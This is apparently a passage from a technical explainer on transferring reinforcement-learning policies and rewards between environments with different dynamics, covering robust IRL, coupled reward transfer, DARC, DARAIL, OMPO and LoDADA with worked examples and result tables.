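D measures the dynamics shift as the largest sum, over all states and actions, of the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities. In the example, D is 0.2, so the bound is 18. Returns in the example range from −9 to 9, so no policy could lose more than 18, and every policy satisfies the bound. The paper describes the bound as tight, but the loss in the example is only 1.8. Like the bound, this loss grows in proportion to D, but it scales with 1/(1−γ) instead of 1/(1−γ)².

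They also use the Bellman flow constraint to give a condition for a matching policy to exist. Once ζ and the target dynamics are known, the constraint is a set of linear equations in the action probabilities, which must have a solution. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the solution may include negative probabilities. Suppose the driver at the icy junction can accelerate, which works half the time, or brake, which keeps the car where it is. Accelerating with probability 2 and braking with probability −1 then solves the equations for the dry-road distribution.

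They train the learner against an opponent that takes control with probability 1−α and makes the worst available move. In the three-state example, an opponent that acts a tenth of the time produces all the accidents in the expert's record. The learner can then choose action 1 every time, and the loss disappears when the learner acts without the opponent.

The main experiment used small grids in which random noise sometimes replaced the intended move. Viano and colleagues varied the noise separately for the expert and the learner. As the expert's noise rose above the learner's, the return of the standard method fell, while the robust version stayed closer to a policy trained on the true reward. With little expert noise, the robust version sometimes did slightly worse, because it was trained to handle disturbances that weren't there. The main plots show the best-performing of several values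 of α, so a designer who has to pick one in advance may get worse results. Choosing α well requires a rough estimate of the difference in dynamics.

### How reward errors reach the target

Even the right kind of reward is estimated with error. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling this error. The *modular* approach estimates the reward in the source environment, then holds it fixed when solving the target environment. The *coupled* approach solves the equations for both environments together.

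If a value q should satisfy q = 1 + 0.9q, the correct answer is 10. An estimate of 9 leaves a *residual* of 1 + 8.1 − 9 = 0.1. The modular approach passes the whole error of 1 to the next stage, but dividing the residual by 1 − 0.9 recovers the missing 1. The coupled equations apply a similar correction, which cancels the main effect of an imperfect fit in the source. The correction relies on estimated source transitions, so errors in those estimates remain, as do errors about the target's transitions.

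Hao and colleagues tested both approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. With 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and the least random of three target policies, they found:

| Measure | Modular | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in state values | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Squared error in Q-values | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Shortfall from the best return | 0.171 | 0.168 |

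The error in state values fell by 92 per cent, but the shortfall in return fell by only about 2 per cent. A policy needs the right ranking of actions, and the modular estimates mostly had that already.

The guarantee for the coupled approach also requires the source data to cover the states and actions that the best policy in the target environment uses. In the lava grid, an expert who always crosses in row 2 provides no data about row 3. Optimising again can send a learner to row 3, but its estimate of the reward there is a guess. The sepsis test avoided this problem because the same transitions remained possible under the altered dynamics.

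### Correcting the source data

If the reward is known, the remaining problem is that practice in the source teaches the wrong consequences. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent practise there but correct its reward for each transition. Their method, DARC, adds

Δr = log T_target(s'|s,a) − log T_source(s'|s,a)

DARC lowers the reward for transitions that are more likely in the source than in the target. It does this with two classifiers, without needing either transition probability. One classifier uses (s,a,s') to estimate the log-odds that the transition came from the target, and the other uses only (s,a). Subtracting the second log-odds from the first gives Δr. This subtraction removes the effect of some actions being more common in one dataset.

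For a risky move in the slip example, with p = 0.01 in the source and 0.10 in the target, the corrections are as follows:

| Outcome | Source probability | Target probability | Δr |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stays on the route | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| The agent slips | 0.01 | 0.10 | +2.30 |

The slip itself earns a bonus, which looks alarming, but slips are rare in the source and the average correction is −0.071 per risky move. Over the short route this comes to −0.14, which lowers its return in the source from 0.881 to 0.739. The safe route still gives 0.84, so the agent learns to take it. (This leaves aside the bonus that DARC also gives for random actions.)

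The average correction is never positive, because it is minus the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. DARC therefore discourages any move whose outcome differs between the environments, even if the difference is an improvement. If the example is reversed, so that p is 0.10 in the source and 0.01 in the target, the short route is best in the target. But its return in the source is 0.546 before the correction and 0.27 after it, so the agent takes the safe route and gets 0.041 less return in the target than the short route would give.

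Eysenbach and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the target's best policy earns a similar return in the source. If the two returns differ by at most some amount, DARC's policy falls short of the best by at most twice that amount, counting the bonus for randomness. The source's best policy may still do badly in the target. For example, a driver can learn on a dry track to drive carefully enough for ice, but a driver who practices only on ice may never learn to drive as fast as a dry track allows.

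They also assume that every transition possible in the target is possible in the source. Taken literally, this rules out any difference in dynamics between two deterministic environments, since each action in a given state has only one result. In practice, the assumption needs to hold along the target's good routes. If a trolley blocks the short corridor only in the target, a robot practising in the open hall gets a huge penalty for entering that corridor and learns to use the long one. SRPO's reference would have drawn the robot towards the trolley. If the trolley is in the source instead, the robot cannot practise using the short corridor, which is the better route in the target.

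### When the source robot is the broken one

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on robots with a joint that worked in the source but not in the target. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) did the reverse, freezing one component of the action at zero in the source and leaving the target robot intact. The two robots then behave alike only when the policy leaves that motor at zero. DARC's reward correction favours leaving it there, so the agent gives up whatever the motor could add. On Ant, the DARC policy also earned less reward in the target than it had during training in the source.

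Their response, DARAIL, returns to state-only imitation. It first trains a DARC policy in the source and records the states it passes through, which should resemble good trajectories in the target. It then trains a second policy to reproduce those pairs of consecutive states under the target's dynamics. Most of the practice still takes place in the source, with one target step for every hundred source steps. The reward for a step is

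R = (1−ρ)·g + ρ·r

where r is the task's reward, g is the classifier's score for resembling the recorded states, and ρ is the transition's probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. When the two dynamics agree, ρ is 1 and the agent receives the task's reward. When a transition is impossible in the target, only the imitation score remains.

Guo and colleagues report that DARAIL outperformed DARC on four simulated robots, and that giving DARC more training or more target data did not close the gap. Imitation can recover performance lost when a policy moves between bodies, but it cannot produce movements that need the frozen motor, because no source trajectory contains them.

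### Matching transitions and selecting data

Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *OMPO*, compare distributions over transitions (s,a,s'). They argue that changing the policy alters which actions follow a state, while changing the dynamics alters which states follow an action, so only the full triple captures both. In the lobby example, the state and its only action are the same in both environments, but the triple that ends in room X makes up 0.09 of transitions in the source and 0.01 in the target.

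OMPO trains a classifier to tell a small buffer of fresh transitions from a large store of old ones, and uses its output to correct for the difference while learning from the old data. The learner collects the fresh transitions itself in its current environment, so, unlike in state matching, it isn't trying to match an old expert's distribution. Luo and colleagues report that OMPO outperformed specialised methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

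A shift may also affect only part of an environment. If the junction is icy and the rest of the road is dry, most of the dry-road recordings are still correct. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) introduces LoDADA, which groups similar transitions into clusters, estimates the difference in dynamics within each, and keeps source transitions from the clusters where the dynamics agree. The paper reports consistent gains over earlier methods under both local and global shifts.

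Experiments support using source data most clearly when the learner has little data from the target environment and much more from source environments where the same actions have nearly the same effects. The test in *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses typical proportions, with a tenth of a standard dataset from the target and about a million samples from a mixture of four sources.

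Theoretical results are more limited. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026), which studies agents that learn from both previously recorded data and new interaction, notes that most guarantees assume identical dynamics. Earlier results for shifted dynamics required restrictive conditions on which regions the agent can reach and how the two environments differ. The paper's framework allows general shifts, but only in environments small enough to list every state.

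### What each approach costs

All of these methods need something from the target, though not the same thing:

| Method | Data from the target | Reward | Overlap between the environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | Enough practice to train a new policy | Inferred from expert states | Source behaviour must reveal the reward along the target's best route |
| Coupled reward transfer | Recorded transitions, without rewards | Inferred from expert states and actions | Source data must cover the target's best policy |
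| DARC | A little practice | Known in the source | The target's best behaviour must be possible and good in the source |
| DARAIL | One step per hundred in the source, after DARC training | Known in the source | The shift must not be too large |
| LoDADA | A small set of recordings | Known | The dynamics must agree in some regions |

Even a small amount of target data can still be risky to collect, because DARC's classifiers need examples of slips in the target to learn that slips are more common there. A learner that avoids the dangerous route from the start never collects those examples.

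SRPO and ASOR already have the task's reward, so they don't need to infer one from expert states, which can at most help them learn faster. A safer way to use the states for this is to infer a reward from them and use it as a potential. Ni and colleagues also tried an inferred reward, r_prior, as a potential, adding λ(γ·r_prior(s') − r_prior(s)) to the task's reward, where λ is a weight. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a term of this form doesn't change the best policy, however misleading r_prior is. In a small room with a hard-to-reach goal and distracting rewards, the learner did better with this term than with the task's reward alone. But Ni and colleagues derived r_prior from a uniform distribution over the room and kept the dynamics fixed, so the test doesn't show how much an expert's states from another environment would help.
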